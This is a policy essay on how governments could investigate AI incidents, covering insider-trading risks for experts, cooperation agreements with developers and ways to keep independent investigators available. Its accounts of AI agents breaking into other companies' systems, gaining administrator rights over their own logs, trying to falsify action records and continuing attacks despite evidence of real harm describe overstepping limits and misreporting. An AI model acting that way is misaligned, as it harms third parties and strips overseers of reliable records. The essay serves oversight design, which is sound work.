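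The engineer can't sell her shares in X on Monday because she has known about the withdrawal since Saturday, even though selling would end her conflict of interest. A prearranged trading plan would not help, since SEC rules generally require someone in her position to wait at least 30 days before the first sale. If X's shares fell 20 per cent on Tuesday, she would have to accept a $400,000 loss. If the failure was not yet public on Friday, she may already have learned too much from the first phone call to sell.

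She should also wait after the announcement. Companies often make insiders wait one or two full trading days so that other investors can absorb the news. Under that rule, she could sell on Thursday, day 7. But if she knows that a second X model has the same fault and the government hasn't announced it, she still can't sell.

### Controls and their cost in speed

Banks use restricted lists to tell staff which companies' shares they may not trade. CAISI could write one in an hour, but everyone who saw a list that named only X would learn that X was in trouble. Someone would also have to decide which hosts, investors and suppliers to add, and revise the list as the diagnosis changed.

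A broader trading ban would be quicker to apply. Before seeing any evidence, each expert could agree not to trade shares in any AI developer, cloud host or chip company, or bet on AI events, until officials lifted the ban. The ban should cover her household, as USDA's does, but exempt diversified funds. Signing would take minutes, and the agreement would reveal nothing about X. The ban would burden an expert who needed to sell shares to buy a house, and some experts might refuse to join. It would also leave an expert's conflict of interest in place, because she would still own whatever she owned on Friday.

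Access logs take almost no time to keep if the government's computers automatically record who opened which file. They don't stop anyone from trading, but if somebody sold a large block of X's shares on Monday, investigators could compare the seller's contacts with a list of 40 people instead of 4,000. Phone calls and conversations are harder to record. Logging every one could slow the technical work, so officials might log only the time each person first learns of a major finding.

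Publishing early would do the most to limit trading on secrets. If the government announced X's withdrawal on Sunday evening instead of Tuesday morning, people who already knew couldn't trade on Monday before the public found out. But hospitals would have over a day less to prepare, and a hasty announcement might be wrong. Officials can make early publication safer by withholding details that would help an attacker.

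Knowing about a government order even a few hours before the public does can matter. When officials told Anthropic at about 1 pm on 12 June to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company was still private, but shares in two of its large investors, Amazon and Alphabet, traded normally until 4 pm. The news was probably not material to companies of that size. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone who knew of such an order three hours before the market closed would have time to sell Anthropic shares, so officials should try to deliver it after the close unless waiting would put people at risk.

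## Cooperation terms agreed before an incident

When a model fails and no law or agreement covers an outside investigation, the developer decides whom to let in, what they may see and how long they may stay. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026. It had been testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had meant to keep them isolated, but about 700 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

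### OpenAI's terms

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to admit two researchers from METR, the evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The researchers published their findings and most of the terms four weeks later. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

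OpenAI limited the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators could not examine similar behaviour by its agents during training since May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions, such as which models took part and whether those models tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigators could not ask how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

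OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had quoted more than 100. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge to analyse the evidence.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps, and by the last visit OpenAI had given them nearly all the relevant transcripts, about 1,300 in total. Without the extra visits after the planned two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of these.

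The investigators never got to run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. They also had too little time to read the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model and the one behind the other 5 per cent of the agents. They found that its summaries often presented the agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that some were deliberately misleading.

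### How independent the inquiry was

Critics complained that three people and six days were far too few, and that OpenAI had excluded the most important questions. They also argued that nobody in another industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could edit it and refuse to invite the investigators back.

The investigators acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". But they stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering their questions frankly and providing more data when asked, and thought the inquiry set an excellent precedent.

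OpenAI controlled the inquiry, as critics said, but its influence probably narrowed the report more than it falsified it. The report listed the questions the investigators could not ask, and it described hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company. It gave a lot of detail about what the agents did in one week but very little about why OpenAI had trained models that would do it.

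METR depends on developers much more for access than for money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so $400,000 of free model use is a small sum to it. But it can't study a secret model unless its developer invites it to. Its staff therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, much as the engineer in version B does with X if she hopes to work there again.

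Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The comparison is fair, but companies can choose among many accountants, while very few groups outside the developers could have done METR's work at OpenAI.

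### METR's agreements with Anthropic

METR later got broader terms from Anthropic. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems in three incidents during security tests. It then signed an agreement for METR to investigate. According to Anthropic, the agreement runs for eight weeks, the two sides can extend it, and METR can see transcripts from outside the incident periods. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

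The agreement helped Anthropic find a fourth incident before METR had begun its analysis. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, and these led it to the incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The terms for METR's more general reviews of Anthropic's safety work have also changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. It can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require some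 redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list in general terms what was missing.

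Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would value details of how the company speeds up its research. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders need to see the evidence and not only an expert's opinion of it, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

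### How air-accident investigators use manufacturers' staff

American air-accident investigators have relied on manufacturers' experts for decades under the party system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation and invites parties with relevant knowledge, such as the airline, the aircraft and engine makers, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a legal right to take part.

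Each party supplies technical specialists, who join small groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders. An NTSB investigator runs each group. The specialists help collect and check the facts, but they don't take part when the NTSB's staff analyse those facts or when its board decides the probable cause. A party can still send the board its own proposed findings.

Party representatives sign a statement agreeing to follow the NTSB's instructions and confirming that they are not there to prepare for a lawsuit. The rules bar lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages. Specialists may pass information to their employer if the employer needs it to prevent another accident, but nobody may release the information publicly without the NTSB's permission.

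The NTSB enforces these rules. In 2011 it expelled American Airlines from an investigation because the airline's technicians had downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing it over. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details and speculated about the cause. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's findings and said it would subpoena any records it needed.

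In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found that the system worked well in most cases, but that the companies helping to investigate a major crash were often the ones that victims' families would sue. The temptation to steer the investigation grew with the sums at stake. RAND recommended that the NTSB strengthen its own staff and bring in outside experts, for example from universities and government laboratories, but did not propose excluding the companies.

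The parties' conflicting interests sometimes help an investigation. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing suggested that a pilot might have caused the fatal movement of the rudder, while the pilots' union blamed a malfunction. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that the rudder had most likely malfunctioned. An AI investigation could benefit similarly by including the victim. Hugging Face, for example, had its own records of the break-in and no reason to make OpenAI look good.

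The party system also needs a strong agency in charge. The NTSB has about 400 employees and can compel testimony, whereas CAISI probably has a few dozen people and no subpoena power. If CAISI copied the system without hiring more staff, X's engineers might end up leading the technical groups in practice.

### What governments can already require

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on risks and safeguards. These arrangements have been useful. In 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in one of its products and that the company had fixed them within one business day. But NIST's public description of the agreements mentions testing and research, not access to logs or staff after a failure.

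Anthropic promised closer cooperation in June 2026, before the government lifted export controls on two of the company's models. Officials had unusual bargaining power then because they were keeping both models off the market. In September, six developers and technology companies made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including a promise to use outside auditors.

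State laws mainly require developers to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law gives officials a clear right to send experts into the company and run the failing model.

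Even the duty to report has gaps. California's definition covers several kinds of incident only if they cause death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to fool an automated scoring program, not people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that meets the definition.

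The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, but they must be independent of every AI developer. This requirement would exclude the engineer in version A, and probably in version B too while she held shares in X. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

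However, these powers apply to models on the EU market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the Commission might have had trouble demanding access to it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for records on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, not for the reasons a model failed. Its investigation began in the summer and was still going on in the autumn, which is too slow for a crisis.

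The president might be able to act faster under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to subpoena records and take sworn testimony. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to require reports about very large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because Congress wrote the act mainly to secure supplies for national defence, a developer could challenge its use in an ordinary safety investigation.

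### What an agreement should contain

X and CAISI could settle most of these matters before an incident. At that stage, X doesn't know whether its own model or a competitor's will fail first, so it may accept terms it would resist once it knew what was in the logs.

The agreement should begin with a list of events that trigger an investigation, such as a model breaking into someone else's computers or disabling its own monitoring. Whether an event qualifies should not depend on X's opinion of the cause. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had been told they were in a simulation and kept saying they believed it. After a longer analysis, it decided that the incidents also involved reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. If its agreement had covered only misaligned models, Anthropic could have sincerely concluded in July that the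 agreement did not apply. CAISI should also be able to start an investigation without X's consent. At OpenAI, 16 days passed between the end of the attack and the agreement to let investigators in.

Once an investigation starts, X should copy its logs and the model's weights to storage that neither its staff nor the model can alter. OpenAI collected its main record of the agents' messages on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then the agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the record. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had changed the messages, but they couldn't be sure.

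X also has to keep good records before a crisis. When the NTSB investigated the 737 MAX panel, it wanted security-camera footage of work done on the panel four months earlier, but Boeing kept such footage for only 30 days. An agreement could specify which records X must keep and for how long, which would make it harder for X to claim during a crisis that a damaging log had never existed.

Investigators need to run the model as well as read about it. Anthropic restarted its Mythos 5 model at various points in one incident and gave it clearer evidence that it was connected to the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it generally continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This could not have been learned from the original transcript, which contained repeated statements that the environment was simulated. OpenAI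 may have had good security reasons for restricting access to its research model, but it could have kept a copy on an isolated machine for investigators. Investigators should also be free to analyse the logs with another company's model.

CAISI should set the questions and the dates, and be able to extend both as it learns more. X could object in writing, and the final report could include its objection. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a full inquiry that covered the causes in training could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. An agreement could provide for both, with a first report on severity within days and a later one on causes. The seven questions at OpenAI would have been a reasonable first stage.

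One clause should let X's employees speak to investigators in private and share confidential information without fear of punishment. It could also release former employees from their confidentiality agreements during an investigation, so the engineer in version B could talk to CAISI on Friday night without calling a lawyer first.

Under OpenAI's newer agreement with Apollo Research, another evaluation group, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This guards against publishing one person's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an accurate statement that Apollo can't otherwise prove. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

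The party system suggests a better role for the engineer in version A than a government job. X could name her in advance as one of its technical representatives. She would help officials find the logs, reproduce the fault and test a repair, but leave the room when they discussed how severe the fault was. Everyone would know that she worked for X. As long as officials did not let her direct their work, she would not be a government employee, so Section 208 would not apply.

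Before the report is published, X should be able to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but not conclusions or embarrassing facts. OpenAI has accepted a similar principle with Apollo, whose findings it can't redact simply because they are unfavourable. Someone other than X should settle disputes about what counts as a secret. Federal officials already face prosecution for leaking trade secrets, so a CAISI official could read the unredacted version and certify whether the removed evidence supported the findings.

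The table compares four existing arrangements on these points.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Air-accident party system | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's invitation | Anthropic's agreement after it found the incidents | An accident the NTSB investigates | The Commission's decision, on legal grounds |
| Preservation of logs | OpenAI copied the main message record a week after the attack | Anthropic had kept enough to search 481 million transcripts | Airlines must preserve wreckage and recordings | Developers of the riskiest models must document serious incidents |
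| Access to the model | None to the main model | Wide-ranging access, including other transcripts | The NTSB can examine and test the aircraft | The Commission can demand access, including source code |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | Both sides; not limited to the incident periods | The NTSB | The Commission |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers | Staff may share confidential information | The NTSB can compel testimony | No express power |
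| Role of company staff | Supplied data and commented on drafts | Supply transcripts and answer questions | Help establish facts but do not decide the cause | Must cooperate but cannot serve as the Commission's experts |
| Redaction and publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | In the October assessment, Anthropic could redact but METR could disclose it | The NTSB publishes; parties need its permission | The Commission must protect trade secrets |

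Anthropic's terms are better than OpenAI's on scope and interviews, but both companies chose whether to have an investigation. CAISI's agreement with X would have the same weakness if X could cancel it after a failure. The government could make the terms a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, which would give X a reason to keep to them. Congress could also give CAISI subpoena power. The NTSB rarely has to force manufacturers to cooperate, partly because they know it has the power to do so.

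### Whether strict terms would make companies hide incidents

A developer that expects a painful investigation may decide not to report a failure. This is a serious objection, because AI incidents are easier to hide than plane crashes. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about those two for a long time. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had detected the attack and cut the agents off.

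Suppose X discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost X $20 million under lenient terms and $50 million under strict ones. If X hides it, there is a 20 per cent chance that others will find out, which would cost X $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Hiding the incident would therefore cost X an expected $40 million, so X would report it under the lenient terms and hide it under the strict ones.

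But the government can change the other numbers too. If better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 30 per cent, hiding the incident would cost X $60 million on average, and X would do better to report it even under strict terms. Larger fines would also help, though California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the calculation. An EU fine of 3 per cent could reach $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, which would add $300 million to the expected cost of hiding at the original 20 per cent chance of discovery.

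Aviation combines strict accident investigations with leniency for people who report lesser problems. Pilots who report an unintentional rule violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use much of the factual evidence. Congress could offer developers something similar. X would pay a smaller fine, or none, if it reported an incident within 24 hours and preserved its logs, and a much larger one if it concealed the incident. Hugging Face, or anyone else the model harmed, could still sue.

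A company might also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing records for outsiders, and a developer with no such duty might never have searched again. Strict terms could make this worse if they applied only to incidents the company had already found. Regular checks of a random sample of logs would reduce the problem, since a company that didn't look would risk someone else finding the incident first.

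There is little evidence of how developers respond to strict terms, because no developer has yet faced them in the United States. Within weeks of OpenAI's inquiry, Anthropic accepted a broader one, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November, so criticism of the first inquiry did not deter either company from cooperating. But both acted voluntarily, while the Hugging Face break-in was in the news, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements still fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

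Lenient terms also have a drawback. According to the footnote in the OpenAI report, the investigators took future invitations into account when they drafted and edited their findings. If every developer had to accept the same terms, investigators could write a harsh report about one developer without losing access to the next.

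## Keeping independent experts available

Cooperation terms can get outsiders into X's offices, but the government still needs people who are available, understand what they see and have little to gain from what they conclude. It will find few of them at short notice unless it has prepared in advance.

### Four lines of independence

An expert can depend on X in four ways. She, her household or her employer may stand to gain or lose money from the finding. Her next job may depend on X or one of its competitors. She may need X's goodwill to see the evidence or to keep doing her work. Finally, her habits of thought may stop her from questioning assumptions she shares with X's engineers.

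The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. No group is good on all four lines.

| Group | Money | Career | Access | Habits of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government specialists | Good | Mixed, since some later join developers | Mixed, unless the law compels X to cooperate | Mixed |
| Academics | Mixed, since some have industry grants | Mixed | Poor | Good |
| Non-profit evaluators | Good | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
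| Auditors whom X hires | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
| X's alumni who have sold their shares | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Poor |
| A rival's engineers | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed |

Money can also reach an expert indirectly. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) criticised similar ties between Jason Matheny, a Biden White House adviser, the staff he hired, and a non-profit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. These ties are weaker than owning shares. A researcher with a grant doesn't lose money when the share price falls, but she may worry about whether the donor will renew the grant.

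### Permanent government specialists

Specialists already on the government's payroll can start within hours, with their clearances complete and their shares sold. The main obstacle to hiring them is pay. The engineer's unvested stock alone is worth $200,000 a year if it vests over three years. Matching that in salary would raise the annual cost of a specialist, including overheads, from about $342,000 to about $542,000. Twenty specialists would then cost $10.8 million a year, more than Congress appropriated for the whole of CAISI in fiscal 2026. US law also limits federal salaries, and even for posts that the government designates as critical, the usual maximum is a cabinet secretary's salary, about $250,000.

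Some experts will work without being paid in shares. METR is a non-profit with no stock to offer, but its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. This is some evidence that a government could recruit good people with salary and interesting work. But METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *Quick takes* that developers' soaring pay limited how many researchers METR could hire.

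Permanent staff also need regular practice on developers' real systems. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. If CAISI's staff did the same at each developer every year, they would already be familiar with X's monitor when it failed.

These specialists would be independent of X but not of the government. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and its staff have seen a director lose his job after four days. Congress could give the center's technical leaders fixed terms so they could report unwelcome findings with less fear of dismissal.

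### How Britain handles its officials' interests

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the first chair of what is now UK AISI in June 2023, while owning stakes in several AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out his agreement with the department's top civil servant. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from his stake in a fourth, Stability AI. He also agreed not to take part in purchasing decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest or share inside information with his outside businesses.

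He sold his shares at their value when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale. The aim was to stop him profiting from anything that happened after his appointment. Unlike Moncef Slaoui's promise to donate his gains, a fixed price also protects the official from a loss, provided the buyer pays. It suits private shares, which can take months to transfer. But an official has to agree the price before a failure. If the engineer fixed a price on the Friday night, she would be overcharging the buyer and might be committing insider trading.

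Hogarth kept his job as a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, though the agreement exempted small passive interests held through a fund. The arrangement was a reasonable compromise for a part-time chair who did not test models himself, but it would be too loose for somebody diagnosing one company's failure.

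The agreement covers only the chair. Civil servants at the institute, including those who came from developers, come under the Civil Service Management Code. They must declare any shares or business interests that they could further through their position, and follow the department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing them. The code leaves the details to the department and does not require a one-year recusal, as the American rule on former employers does. Managers can therefore fit the restrictions to the person, but outsiders can't easily tell how strict managers have been with someone like Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI.

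### A reserve of experts cleared in advance

Vetting outside experts before an emergency is a cheaper way to have more people ready. The US health department does this with doctors and nurses, who keep their usual jobs and work for the government when it calls them up after a disaster.

CAISI could appoint AI experts to a similar reserve as special government employees, whose 130-day limit counts only the days they serve, not the days they are on the list. They would complete their security checks before an incident. Since nobody knows whose model will fail, members would sell their shares in every frontier developer and agree not to buy more. Members who used to work for a developer would get written releases from their old confidentiality agreements. Twice a year, members would practise finding a fault planted in a model, which would also show CAISI who was good at it.

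Suppose the reserve had 40 members. If 60 per cent could come at short notice, and three-quarters of those had no recent tie to X, 18 could start work that weekend. A retainer of $50,000 per member, plus $25,000 per member for checks, training and computing, would cost $3 million a year. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a reserve could cost much less than a permanent staff of the same size.

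Selling the shares would be the hardest condition to accept. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023 and roughly $1.23 trillion in early December 2026. Each share has risen by less than the company's total value because Anthropic has issued many new shares, but an engineer who sold hers in 2023 still gave up a very large gain. A reserve might therefore attract mainly people who never had much stock, and they may know the newest models least well. Congress could help a little by letting reserve members postpone the tax on their sales, which special government employees can't do now. Current employees of developers could not join without a waiver covering their employers' interests.

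Universities and national laboratories are the obvious places to find members who have never worked for a developer. Many of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, which private organisations run for the government under long-term contracts. US procurement rules require these centers to be objective, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. In return, they are allowed to see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors do not.

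Those rules mainly cover the organisation, so a center with no stake in X could still send a scientist who owned X's shares, unless its contract or its own policy prevented this. Section 208 would not apply to her because she would be a contractor's employee. CAISI could bring her under the main ethics laws by borrowing her under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The centers also have ties to developers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

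### The EU's scientific panel

The EU already has a standing group of outside experts. In June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of 60 people to advise on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members it dismisses.

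Past employment at an AI developer does not automatically bar an expert from the European Commission's scientific panel. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked applicants to declare relevant jobs from the previous five years, relatives' interests and any shareholding above €10,000 in a relevant company. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, or appoint her but keep her out of certain drafting, discussions or votes. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, as members.

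The ban on contracts does not clearly cover an expert whose employer has the contract. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, runs Apollo Research, which charges developers for evaluations. The Commission can manage this by giving work on Apollo's customers to somebody else, since the regulation requires it to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks.

Critics disagreed about whether the Commission could manage these conflicts. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that it could not, because AI companies had funded so many academics and think tanks. It also warned that companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argued, in effect, that the best experts often have industry ties, and that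 this need not be a problem if the panel also had a fair number of members without such ties and was impartial as a group.

Impartiality as a group is a reasonable standard when all 60 members vote. It offers less protection in an investigation, because one expert with a conflict could be a third of the team. The Commission may give a task to one lead expert and two contributors, and only those three may see the confidential information they request from a developer.

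The panel also works slowly. To ask for a developer's information, the lead expert needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 people, and the AI Office must then agree that the request is necessary. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, nearly three months after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Commission could shorten such delays by choosing a few members in advance to be on call for emergencies.

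### Non-profit and commercial evaluators

Some evaluation groups accept payment from AI companies, but METR does not, and it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Under the earlier policy Barnes described, METR was open to donations from developers' staff who were not senior decision-makers. METR does make heavy use of the companies' models free of charge. It says that its report on a company will disclose any conflict it can't remove.

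Apollo Research normally charges the companies it evaluates a market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars Apollo from accepting fees that depend on the result, or any other grants or investments from those companies. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation. So the engineer could not evaluate X's model at Apollo while she owned X's shares, even though section 208 would not apply to her there.

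METR's policy gives it more financial independence than Apollo, which could lose a customer by writing a harsh report. Both still need developers to give them access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option". METR had faced the same difficulty in its inquiry at OpenAI. A government could pay for evaluations itself and obtain access by law or agreement, so that a developer could not punish an evaluator for its conclusions.

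Relying on these groups in an emergency also means trusting them with secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which limit what each employee knows. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, but believed the attackers had accessed no sensitive information. A group that held X's weights during a crisis would be a much more attractive target.

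### Auditors hired by the companies

External auditors hired by AI companies may soon be another source of outside experts. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies later accepted a set of deadlines, given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

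These promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as an instruction to "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

In an emergency, an auditor who had spent months at X would know its staff, records and monitor, and officials could question the auditor within hours. But X would have chosen and paid the auditor. If the auditor had approved the monitor in February and it failed in March, they would also be judging their own work.

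An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make auditors more honest. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

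Developers could similarly pay into a fund, which CAISI would use to pay the auditors it assigned to them. The results might be weaker for AI, because anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution reading, while two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. CAISI would also have few qualified auditors to assign. The government could at least copy two rules from American financial auditing, which bar auditors from owning shares in a client and require the lead partner to hand over to someone else after five years.

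### Paired teams

A paired team separates explaining from deciding. People with ties to X explain how its model works, and people without such ties judge what the failure means. The team might work like this:

1. The deciders read the raw logs, then write down their questions and a first estimate of the severity.
2. The explainers answer in writing and name a record or test that supports each answer.
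3. The deciders may act on a warning at once, but they check a reassuring answer before relying on it.
4. The explainers correct factual errors in a draft that leaves out the judgement of severity.
5. The deciders write the conclusion and list any important claim they could not check.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. American air-accident investigators separate fact-finding from judgement in a similar way, and the EU panel can let a member with a conflict of interest do some work but not vote. In the experiments on bias, people's estimates shifted to favour the side they represented, which is a reason to have the decision-makers record their own estimates first.

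In the United States, explainers with shares in X would normally have to stay outside the government, because section 208 covers advice as well as decisions. They could answer questions as X's representatives or as outside witnesses.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Time to start | Knowledge of X's model | Independence from X | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent specialists | Hours | Moderate, if they have tested it before | High on money, mixed on career | $342,000 a person each year, or about $542,000 with higher pay |
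| Reserve | One or two days | Low to moderate | High on money, mixed on habits of thought | About $3 million a year for 40 people |
| Non-profit evaluators | 16 days at OpenAI, perhaps two with an agreement in place | Moderate | High on money, low on access | Donors pay; METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months |
| Auditors whom X hires | Hours, once in place | Probably high | Low on money and access | X pays |
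| Paired team | Hours, if the deciders are ready | High | Depends on the deciders | Extra staff time |

Three of these figures are evidence: Egan and colleagues' estimate of $342,000, the 16 days before OpenAI agreed to let investigators in, and the $71 million that METR reported. The other figures and all the ratings are judgements or follow from invented numbers.

The best combination is probably a small permanent staff who make the decisions, a reserve that gives them enough people to test the model, and experts with ties to X who explain the model. A non-profit evaluator could investigate separately, without seeing those experts' diagnosis. X's auditor should hand over its records and answer questions, but should not judge controls it approved.

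### The engineer's role

The table shows what the engineer could do under this combination. In the last column, she had joined the reserve and sold her shares three months before the incident.

| | Version A: on leave from X | Version B: still owns her shares | Version B: in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | X's technical representative | Outside witness | Government analyst, if the agency authorises it |
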